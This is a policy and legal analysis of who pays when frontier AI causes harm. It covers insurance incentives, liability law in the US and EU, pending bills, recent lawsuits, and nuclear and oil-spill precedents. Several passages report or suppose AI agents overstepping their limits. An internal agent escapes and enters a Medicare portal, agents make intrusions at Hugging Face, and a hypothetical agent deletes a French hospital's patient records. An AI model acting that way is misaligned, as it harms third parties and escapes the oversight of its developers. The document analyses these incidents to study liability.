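### When insurers have made clients safer

Trout collected cases in which insurance reduced harm despite moral hazard, and cases in which it did not. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, which did not fund the research. The framework consists of two questions: whether firms take too little care to begin with, and whether the insurer has both the means and a reason to change that.

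Some of the better evidence on how insurance affects safety comes from car insurance. Car insurers paid for a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one American study, drivers who chose to let insurers monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer once monitored. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces rare, severe accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but has little effect on frequent small releases, or even increases them.

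According to Trout, insurers do best under several conditions:

- They have a few large clients. Policies above roughly $100 million get much more attention than small ones, because one inspection can prevent a very large loss.
- The risk is a rare catastrophe that would hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but outsiders have no such influence.
- Liability is clear and strict, so that preventing harm is a better investment than legal manoeuvring.
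- The insurer specialises in the industry, or its clients own it.

Without these conditions, insurance can make matters worse. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients bury damaging information, and some employment insurers coached companies more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating staff well. Insurers also struggled with asbestos, because the claims came decades after the exposure. Crime is difficult for insurers because criminals adapt to whatever protection the client has, and kidnappers may prefer insured victims.

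Frontier AI meets some of the conditions: it has only a few major developers, and the worst accidents would hurt people who are not their customers. Insurers could also correct overconfidence, which Trout considers a more serious problem among the major developers than inability to pay. Suppose a solvent developer believes that a precaution would reduce the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, when the true figures are ten times higher. It expects to save $10 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it does nothing, even though it is liable for the full $20 billion. An insurer with a more accurate estimate would charge it a premium that made the precaution worthwhile.

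But the technology changes quickly, courts have not settled who is liable, and much of the danger comes from deliberate misuse. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate for major developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers are moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American insurers asked regulators this year for permission to exclude AI from business policies. State regulators had approved over 80 per cent of these requests by April. Most older policies do not mention AI, so they probably still cover it, but exclusions could become normal when companies renew.

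A few specialists have moved in the other direction. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and now insures its performance. Their limits are only $25–50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, enough to pay for 1.5 per cent of the $20 billion disaster. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. Trout also found that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters that most worry governments.

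CSIS names three main obstacles to insuring AI: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see what their clients are doing. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers rely on most clients not having accidents at the same time. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, talks between federal and state regulators about exclusions, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, and licensed organisations to verify companies' safety measures. The last proposal matters most for the incentive to take care, because the outcome in the insurance example depends on whether the insurer can see the precaution.

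The exclusions show that insurers are not eager to offer AI cover, but most of them concern ordinary businesses that use AI, so a large developer might still be able to get cover if the law required it. More liability could make insurers even less willing to offer it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

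### The case for a safe harbour

Other proposals would reduce liability in exchange for outside checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to have a private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would bar tort claims (lawsuits over civil wrongs) against them for harm that users cause by misusing their models. The government would authorise and supervise the certifiers.

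Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for an ordinary government agency to regulate well. Several private bodies could try different standards and compete on cost and methods. They could examine the whole company, including its internal models, and pass safety information between rivals, who might breach competition law if they shared it directly. Since the scheme is voluntary, developers would join only if it was better for them than ordinary liability.

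The economic argument for protecting developers from claims over misuse starts from the fact that they receive only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose an open-weight model would be worth $500 million a year to its users but earn its developer only $20 million, and misuse would cause $60 million a year of expected harm. Publishing the model would do far more good than harm, but a developer liable for the misuse would lose $40 million a year, so it would keep the model private. The same could happen with a closed model that helps researchers with legitimate biology work but might occasionally help a criminal. Another argument for protection is that the user who commits the crime is more obviously to blame than the company that made a general-purpose tool.

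This is a serious argument against broad liability for misuse, but a weaker one for Ball's particular scheme. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies of it, so it might be unable to meet the standard. Ball acknowledges this difficulty and says the solution is unclear. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change as models improved. A government could also subsidise valuable open models instead of leaving victims of misuse to bear the losses.

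In the main example, suppose a user's misuse causes the $20 billion of harm. An uncertified, solvent developer under strict liability would pay $140 million a year for the precaution and expected damages. If certification requires the precaution and costs another $10 million, joining costs $50 million in total, so the developer joins. But a rival certifier that did not require the precaution could offer the same protection for $10 million. Developers would prefer it, the expected harm would return to $200 million a year, and no developer would pay for any of it. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but the outcome would depend on how strictly the government supervised the certifiers.

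AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that private certifiers lose no money if they are wrong. Car insurers want accurate safety ratings because they pay for crashes, and compulsory liability insurance would give AI insurers the same incentive. The Gujarat experiment supports this objection in cases where companies choose and pay their own certifiers.

A milder alternative is for courts to use voluntary standards to judge whether a company was reasonably careful. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can already do this, so thorough documentation can reduce a careful developer's liability. A developer that followed a good standard would have some protection, but a victim could still argue that the standard was inadequate.

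*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives, because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. But in a post for LawAI, Weil accepts that some contributions to risk are too remote for a lawsuit. For example, if a developer publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leaders then cut corners to stay ahead, no court could sensibly make the first developer pay for the resulting harm.

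The law could resolve part of this disagreement by separating misuse from accidents. Ball's protection covers harm by users, while Trout thinks insurance can reduce accidents but does little against deliberate attacks. A law could make developers strictly liable for what their own agents do and protect certified developers from claims over what users do. Strict liability would then cover the intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, since no user had asked for either.

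### How large are the incentives?

The model shows which way an incentive pushes, but not whether it is strong enough to change a real company's decision. It assumes that the developer cares only about its present assets, but Trout objects that companies also care about future profits. If a disaster would also destroy $4 billion of future profits, the precaution would save the $5 billion developer another $20 million, or $45 million in all, so the developer would take it without any reform. Competition can discourage precautions. If the precaution delayed a release and lost $100 million in sales, even a solvent developer liable for all the harm would skip it. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

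Nobody has measured these amounts for frontier AI, and the chance of a disaster is even less certain. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the US government could start by requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Estimates from several insurers would at least show how much they disagree. Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have identified it, even with poor data. They did badly with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, which they had not thought to price.

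## Statutes and court claims: who can sue an AI developer, and where

The economic models assume that victims can win damages in court, and the Trump administration is relying on a similar assumption. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports doubts among legal experts, because few precedents establish who pays for the damage a rogue agent does or how careful its developer has to be. A victim's chances depend heavily on whether they were using the model, what kind of loss they suffered and where they live.

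### Negligence claims in the United States

Accident law in the United States is mainly state law, so the details vary. To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss for which the law allows damages.

A company whose own conduct creates a risk of physical injury generally owes reasonable care to everyone it could foreseeably hurt. Courts are more reluctant to find a duty when the company only made it easier for somebody else to do harm. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe shooting victims a duty to market and distribute guns carefully, partly because the connection between the makers and the shootings was too remote. A developer could cite such cases if a criminal used its model, but they are much less relevant if an AI agent breaks into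 a hospital's computers without anyone asking it to.

Causation is another obstacle in misuse cases. A claim fails if the hacker would have found the same instructions with a search engine, because the model's answer then made no difference. Even if the answer did make a difference, the developer can argue that the hacker's crime relieves it of liability. Courts tend to reject this argument when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as might be the case if a developer released a model with strong hacking abilities and no filters.

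Many claims by businesses would fail because US courts usually refuse negligence damages for purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses for income they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. An AI agent that shut down a network many hospitals relied on could cause the same kind of loss. Courts have not settled whether deleted data count as damaged property.

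Separate rules cover computer intrusions, but they offer little help to victims of minor ones. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a company could not sue over unwanted emails that had neither damaged its computers nor impaired their operation. For the same reason, there might be no liability when an agent reads a server's files and leaves it working, as in the Medicare case.

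The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue and covers some computers outside the United States. However, it requires intentional access and expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that lawmakers wrote such intent requirements with human perpetrators in mind. Ohm thought state tort law could adapt to AI agents, but also encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

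### Is a model a product?

US product liability law avoids some of these problems. In most states, bystanders as well as buyers can sue the manufacturer of a defective product that injures them. They must still prove a defect, which for a faulty design often means showing that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, such as the same agent with a monitor that could stop it. A claimant can also argue that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger.

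Developers can argue that product liability law does not cover a model because it is a service, or because its answers are ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it.

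An escaped internal agent may not count as a product, even if a chatbot does. Product liability generally applies to things a company has sold or otherwise supplied to others. OpenAI had not supplied anyone with the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so someone harmed by a similar agent would probably have to sue for negligence instead.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 settled that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its own later updates introduce.

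A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
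- If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect was the cause.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence. A hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective.

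When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets victims sue its EU importer or authorised representative or, if there is neither, the EU company that stored or shipped the product. The AI Act already requires model developers outside the EU to appoint a representative. These representatives seem to fit the directive's definition of an authorised representative, though no court has decided this.

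The directive's most important limits for AI accidents are on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, so hospitals, companies and ministries cannot. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. It excludes purely economic loss and damage to property used only for professional purposes. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result. The directive does not cover an internal agent unless someone has placed it on the European market or put it into service there.

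The directive takes effect through national laws, and 9 December is also the deadline for passing them. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Victims in countries that miss the deadline will have a weaker position, because one private party cannot enforce a directive directly against another. Judges must still interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as possible, and victims may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. The old rules will matter for years even in countries that meet the deadline. A model released in Europe in November 2026, for example, falls under them at least until its developer changes it substantially.

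### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered some of the victims whom the product directive leaves out. It would have applied to claims based on fault under national law. Both companies and individuals could have used it, for any loss their national law recognised. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system. In certain cases, a claimant who proved the developer's fault would not have had to prove that this fault caused the system's harmful output.

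The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some industry groups and governments considered the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the product directive. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of leaving victims with legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies.

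The incidents of 2026 revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that MEPs Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak have pointed to gaps in the law. They argue that the public and European businesses lack full protection when large companies' experiments cause harm. Supporters want new AI liability legislation, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

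The AI Act allows fines against developers, but the money goes to public funds, so it does not resolve the supporters' complaint about compensation. Reviving the old text would not fully resolve it either, because the disclosure rules covered high-risk systems, a legal category based on uses such as hiring and medical devices. An internal agent under test would probably not have qualified. A 2024 study for the European Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose models.

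### Proposed US liability rules

Several American proposals would deal more directly with claims by third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also says the draft aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages from developers.

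Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Covering unintended actions avoids the main weakness of the hacking statute. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties instead. Those punish a developer but do not compensate a victim, so the liability clause would be important for anyone seeking damages. The sponsors describe their proposal as a floor that states could exceed.

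Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. The bill would therefore help victims if it added to state negligence law, but could hurt them if it replaced that law.

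An older bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* of 2025, would build on product liability and create a federal right to sue. Unlike the EU directive, it would cover harm to businesses as well as consumers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the possible claims as defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects present at deployment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive court papers, or stop deploying their systems there. This would remove a common delay for American victims of foreign AI. A French or Brazilian victim of American AI would need a similar law in their own country.

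States could also act without Congress. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. A developer that released a model's parameters would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from altered copies. Users, universities and companies that merely deploy a model would be exempt. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Under the strict liability bill, victims would not have to prove a defect, but the bill covers only catastrophes, so it would probably not help one hospital with a $10 million loss.

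### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Most prominent injury claims come from users or their families. People who never used the model have brought other kinds of claims, especially over copyright.

| Claim | Claimant | Outcome, or question raised |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | Mother of a user who died by suicide | Product liability claim survived in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
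| *Raine v. OpenAI*, California, filed August 2025 | Parents of a 16-year-old user who died by suicide | Whether ChatGPT's design was defective and OpenAI was negligent |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams against OpenAI and Microsoft, California, filed December 2025 | Estate of a woman killed by her son, a ChatGPT user | Whether a developer is liable to a user's victim |
| Claim over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, British Columbia, filed March 2026 | Family of an injured girl | Whether OpenAI should have warned the police about the attacker, whose account it had banned |
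| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | Radio host about whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California | Authors | $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich | German music rights society | GEMA won at first instance in November 2025 |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London | Picture agency | Getty lost most of its claim in November 2025 |

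*Garcia* is the most important of these for product liability, but it settled before any court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The Adams claim is closer to cross-border harm because the victim had no agreement with the developer, but it still alleges that the chatbot influenced a user, who then acted. A claim over an autonomous agent would be simpler in that respect, because no human decision would come between the agent and the damage.

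The Tumbler Ridge claim involves a victim abroad who was a stranger to the developer. It depends on a duty to warn about a dangerous customer, so even a victory would do little to settle whether there is a duty to control an agent. Such claims can also end before judgment, as in Tran's example of the Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation.

The copyright cases are the best evidence that courts outside the United States can rule on foreign developers' models. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them, which infringed copyright in Germany. The London case shows the limits of territorial law. Getty dropped its main complaint about training because it could not prove that the training took place in the UK, and the court held that the model itself was not an infringing copy. Copyright owners also have an advantage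 over other victims, such as a hospital that has been attacked, because they can often reproduce the infringement by typing in a prompt and recording the answer.

### A French hospital and a Californian developer

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is testing an internal agent in March 2027. The agent gets onto the internet, enters the network of a private hospital in Lyon and deletes its patient records. The hospital spends $3 million on recovery and loses $7 million in income from cancelled operations. A patient is also injured because a doctor cannot see an allergy warning.

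**Jurisdiction.** The hospital can sue in Lyon, because French law gives jurisdiction to the courts of the place where the damage occurred. It could also sue in California, where the developer has its headquarters. The developer might then ask the Californian court to send the case to France as the more convenient place for trial. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court approved this in a case about a plane crash in Scotland, and held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less respect than an American's. Judges often send a case abroad only if the defendant accepts the foreign court's authority, which would help the hospital later.

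**Applicable law.** A French court would apply French law under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which generally points to the country where the damage occurs. French law requires anyone who causes damage through fault to repair it, and has no general bar on purely economic loss. It also imposes strict liability for things in a person's keeping, although it is doubtful whether this extends to software. In California, the court would weigh the interests of the two jurisdictions, and the developer would argue for California's narrower rules. The choice could determine who recovers and for what:

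| Loss | California negligence law | EU product directive | French fault law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury | Recoverable | Recoverable only if the agent is a product on the EU market or in service there | Recoverable |
| Hospital's recovery costs | Uncertain, since data may not count as property | Not covered | Recoverable |
| Hospital's lost income | Probably not, unless property damage caused it | Not covered | Recoverable |

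Claimants must still prove fault and causation for every recoverable loss in the first and last columns. The new European directive does not help the hospital and, because the developer had kept the agent for internal use, it may not help the patient either.

**Evidence.** The hospital's own logs may show what happened on its network, but the instructions, the agent's reasoning and any warnings are on the developer's computers. French courts can order a party to produce particular documents, but they don't require each side to search its files for the other as broadly as American courts do. A US statute partly makes up for this by letting a federal court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. The judge can refuse, and the hospital must know roughly what to ask for.

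**Enforcement.** If the hospital wins in Lyon and the developer has no assets in France, the hospital must ask a California court to enforce the judgment. State law will govern enforcement unless the United States has by then ratified the 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments, which it signed in 2022.

California enforces most foreign money judgments if the foreign court was impartial and had a proper basis for jurisdiction over the defendant. The developer would probably dispute jurisdiction. American courts generally ask whether the defendant itself created the connection with the place where it was sued, and the developer could argue that it never aimed anything at France because the agent chose the target. The hospital would reply that a company that runs such an agent with a route to the internet should expect it to reach systems anywhere. No established precedent settles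 this question.

Audit and disclosure records would help at most of these steps, although the hospital could not get all of them without a court order.

| What the hospital must show | Record that would help | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent came from this developer | Agent logs; incident report | Court order, unless the developer notifies the hospital |
| The developer could foresee an intrusion abroad | Its accounts of earlier incidents | Public if the developer published them |
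| The developer took too little care | Safety framework; audit findings; results of monitoring tests | Framework public; audit reports redacted |
| Better precautions would have prevented the damage | Time-stamped logs showing when a monitor could have stopped the agent | Court order |

A published framework may be the most useful of these at the start. If the developer had promised to monitor every internal agent and its logs showed that nobody had monitored this one, the hospital would have good evidence of carelessness. But a favourable audit could help the developer defend itself. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but that alone does not stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

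Good records could determine whether the hospital sues. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that it has a 60 per cent chance of tracing the agent, a 50 per cent chance of then proving fault and causation, and an 80 per cent chance of collecting if it wins. Its overall chance is 24 per cent, so a $10 million claim is worth $2.4 million on average. If the lawsuit costs $3 million, the hospital will not sue. If good records raise the first two chances to 90 and 70 per cent, the claim is worth about $5 million and the hospital will sue.

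### Have lawsuits changed what developers do?

An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of lawsuits can make frontier developers more careful, and some events are consistent with this. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued. In October 2025, five months after the *Garcia* ruling, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18.

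Neither change by itself is good evidence of deterrence, because both companies also faced bad publicity and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, either of which could have prompted the same decisions. Unlike a hospital in Lyon, the young users these changes protected are customers the companies want to keep, and their parents can sue at home.

Statutes and early rulings show which claims are possible and which arguments a judge will hear, but not whether liability makes developers more careful. To find that out, researchers would need to observe developers' precautions before and after a change in the law, ideally alongside developers whom the change did not affect. The EU directive is of limited use for this, because the largest developers all sell in Europe and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers four months before the directive's start date. Researchers could compare how carefully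 the same developer monitors the products it sells in Europe, which the directive covers, and its internal agents, which the directive probably does not cover.

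## Historical comparison: liability and reporting rules for nuclear, oil and space accidents

Courts have decided too few claims over AI accidents to show whether foreign victims get paid. Nuclear power, oil shipping and space flight have much longer records. In each, governments agreed on special rules because an accident could hurt people in another country who would struggle to win an ordinary lawsuit.

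| | Nuclear power | Oil tankers | Space objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The plant's operator alone | The ship's owner | The launching state, even for a private launch |
| Does fault matter? | No | No, with a few exceptions such as war | Only for damage in space |
| Money available per accident | About $16.3 billion in the US; €1.5 billion under the main European treaties | Up to about $1 billion | No limit |
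| Who provides it | Insurers, other operators, governments | Insurers and companies that import oil | The launching state |
| Where victims claim | Usually the courts of the country where the accident happened | The courts of the country where the pollution occurred | Through their own government |
| Notice to other countries | Governments must notify "forthwith" | The ship's captain must report to the nearest coastal state | No general duty to warn before debris falls |

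### Nuclear power in the United States

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the limit works. The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public and gives up most legal defences after a severe release. The money comes from two layers:

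1. Each plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damages are higher, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.

A 5 per cent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether to pay anything beyond that. Owners contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

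The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers had money ready for families by the time the governor recommended a partial evacuation. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003, and insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. No accident has yet required payments from the second layer.

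The US limit on nuclear liability is low compared with the damages from the worst accidents. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay to insure the worst losses they could cause. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money and may get it sooner than through ordinary litigation.

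Removing the liability limit would not solve the problem by itself. Japanese nuclear operators have unlimited liability, but their government still had to intervene financially after Fukushima. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable safety information in Japan's nuclear governance before the disaster. Unlimited liability did not prevent this, although we cannot tell from one accident how many others the threat of damages prevented.

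### The nuclear treaties

European governments agreed the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention, meant for countries worldwide, followed in 1963. Both make the nuclear operator liable for accidents even when it is not at fault, and both exempt its suppliers. The IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* gives two reasons for the exemption. Victims avoid a long dispute over which company was responsible, and insurers can concentrate their capacity on one policy instead of spreading it over every company involved. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, so that one court can divide the limited compensation fairly. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), an industry fact sheet, adds that courts may not discriminate against foreign victims and that other member countries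 must enforce the judgments.

For decades, the Paris Convention set a low minimum liability for nuclear operators. The minimum was about €6 million until 2022 and is now €700 million, according to *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021), by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Under a supplementary treaty, the operator's government provides up to €500 million more, and the member governments together provide up to another €300 million. Governments agreed to these increases in 2004, but they did not take effect until 2022. The NEA attributes the delay partly to an EU requirement that its members ratify together, and partly to long negotiations with insurers. In most member countries, insurers still do not cover injury claims brought more than ten years after an accident, so operators must find other financial security for them.

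Many countries also remain outside the nuclear liability treaties. A 1997 treaty created an international fund and reserved half of it for cross-border damage. The IAEA estimated that the fund could provide about $411 million if most countries joined. The treaty had 11 members in 2021, including the United States, and the NRC now estimates that the fund would add about $57 million in compensation for an accident in the United States. China has similar rules in its national law but has not joined any of the liability treaties. Where two countries have no treaty in common, victims face the same questions as the hospital in Lyon about which court hears the case and which law applies.

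### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* recounts that on Monday, a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant walked past a radiation detector and set off its alarm. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* describes the contamination in Sweden as the first international signal of the accident.

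After the Chernobyl accident, farmers across Europe lost crops and milk sales. West Germany demanded that the Soviet Union pay its farmers, the US state of Oregon planned to bill $73,000 for radiation tests, and an Italian farmer sued for $730. Malone concluded that the Soviet Union was responsible under international law but that enforcement was "virtually impossible". The Soviet Union had not joined either liability convention and paid foreign victims nothing.

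Malone found some support for the claims in a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, Canada, whose fumes damaged forests in Washington State. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for the pollution, but Canada had agreed to the arbitration in advance. Britain considered claiming compensation over Chernobyl but hesitated, because a successful claim could have helped Scandinavian countries demand payment for acid rain from British power stations. A government with its own AI developers might hesitate for the same reason.

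Governments agreed on notification much faster, adopting a convention five months after the accident. It entered into force a month later. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to notify any countries the radiation may affect, directly or through the IAEA, and to do so "forthwith". The government must state what happened, when and where, and then share what it knows about the cause, the likely spread and the protective measures it has taken. The NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia.

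The convention imposes much lighter obligations on governments than the liability treaties do, which probably explains some of its popularity. It sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. The country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether the release could matter abroad, and any member can opt out of binding dispute settlement.

The nuclear convention requires every member to name a contact point that is available at all hours. This modest provision would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's notice waited almost 36 hours in a general mailbox. However, the convention places the duty to report on governments. The US government could have passed on only what OpenAI had told it, so a similar AI convention would need national laws that require developers to report such intrusions to their own governments. A large nuclear accident is also harder to keep secret. Swedish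 instruments detected Chernobyl within two days, but nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion before OpenAI reported it.

### Oil tankers

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England and polluted British and French coasts. Governments responded with a liability treaty in 1969 and a compensation fund in 1971, and replaced both with stronger versions in 1992. The owner of a tanker is liable even if not at fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

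If the owner's share is too small, the 1992 Fund pays the rest, up to a combined limit of 203 million special drawing rights, according to the IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026). A special drawing right is a unit based on several currencies, and the limit is worth roughly $270 million. Countries can also join a supplementary fund, which raises the total to as much as $1 billion. The oil industry pays for both funds, and governments manage them. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 150 incidents in over 45 years.

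The system can handle many small claims. After the tanker *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippines in 2023, the 1992 Fund and the ship's insurer approved assessments of 38,930 claims. By November 2025 they had paid 34,063 and rejected 3,512 (IOPC Funds, 2025). The Fund's members also set a £5 million levy on oil companies towards the remaining payments. Because the Fund can collect money after an accident, it does not have to predict every loss.

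The arrangement is weaker when shipowners evade the insurance rules. At a meeting in November 2025, member governments discussed the growing fleet of tankers that carry Russian oil. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports a concern that the 1992 Fund might have to pay more if one of these ships spilled oil and its owner or insurer failed to pay. Companies that follow the rules would then cover the unpaid costs.

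### What reduced oil spills?

Tankers now spill far less than they did in the 1970s. Seatrade Maritime gives averages of more than 300,000 tonnes a year for that decade, about a third of that for the 1980s and 1990s, and around 20,000 tonnes for the 2000s. ITOPF (2026), an industry-funded body that advises on spills, counted six spills of more than seven tonnes each in 2025, totalling about 4,000 tonnes. The number of spills has stopped falling, averaging seven a year so far this decade compared with 6.3 in the 2010s.

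It is difficult to say how much of this is due to liability. The original liability treaty took effect in 1975, before the large fall of the 1980s, but new rules on tanker design and operation arrived in the same period. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989, a single US statute raised the country's liability limits and required double hulls, which put a second wall between the oil and the sea. An international rule required double hulls for new tankers from 1993, and owners gradually retired older ships, so the timing fits the fall in the 2000s quite well. But higher international liability limits also took effect in 1996, and many ports inspected ships more strictly.

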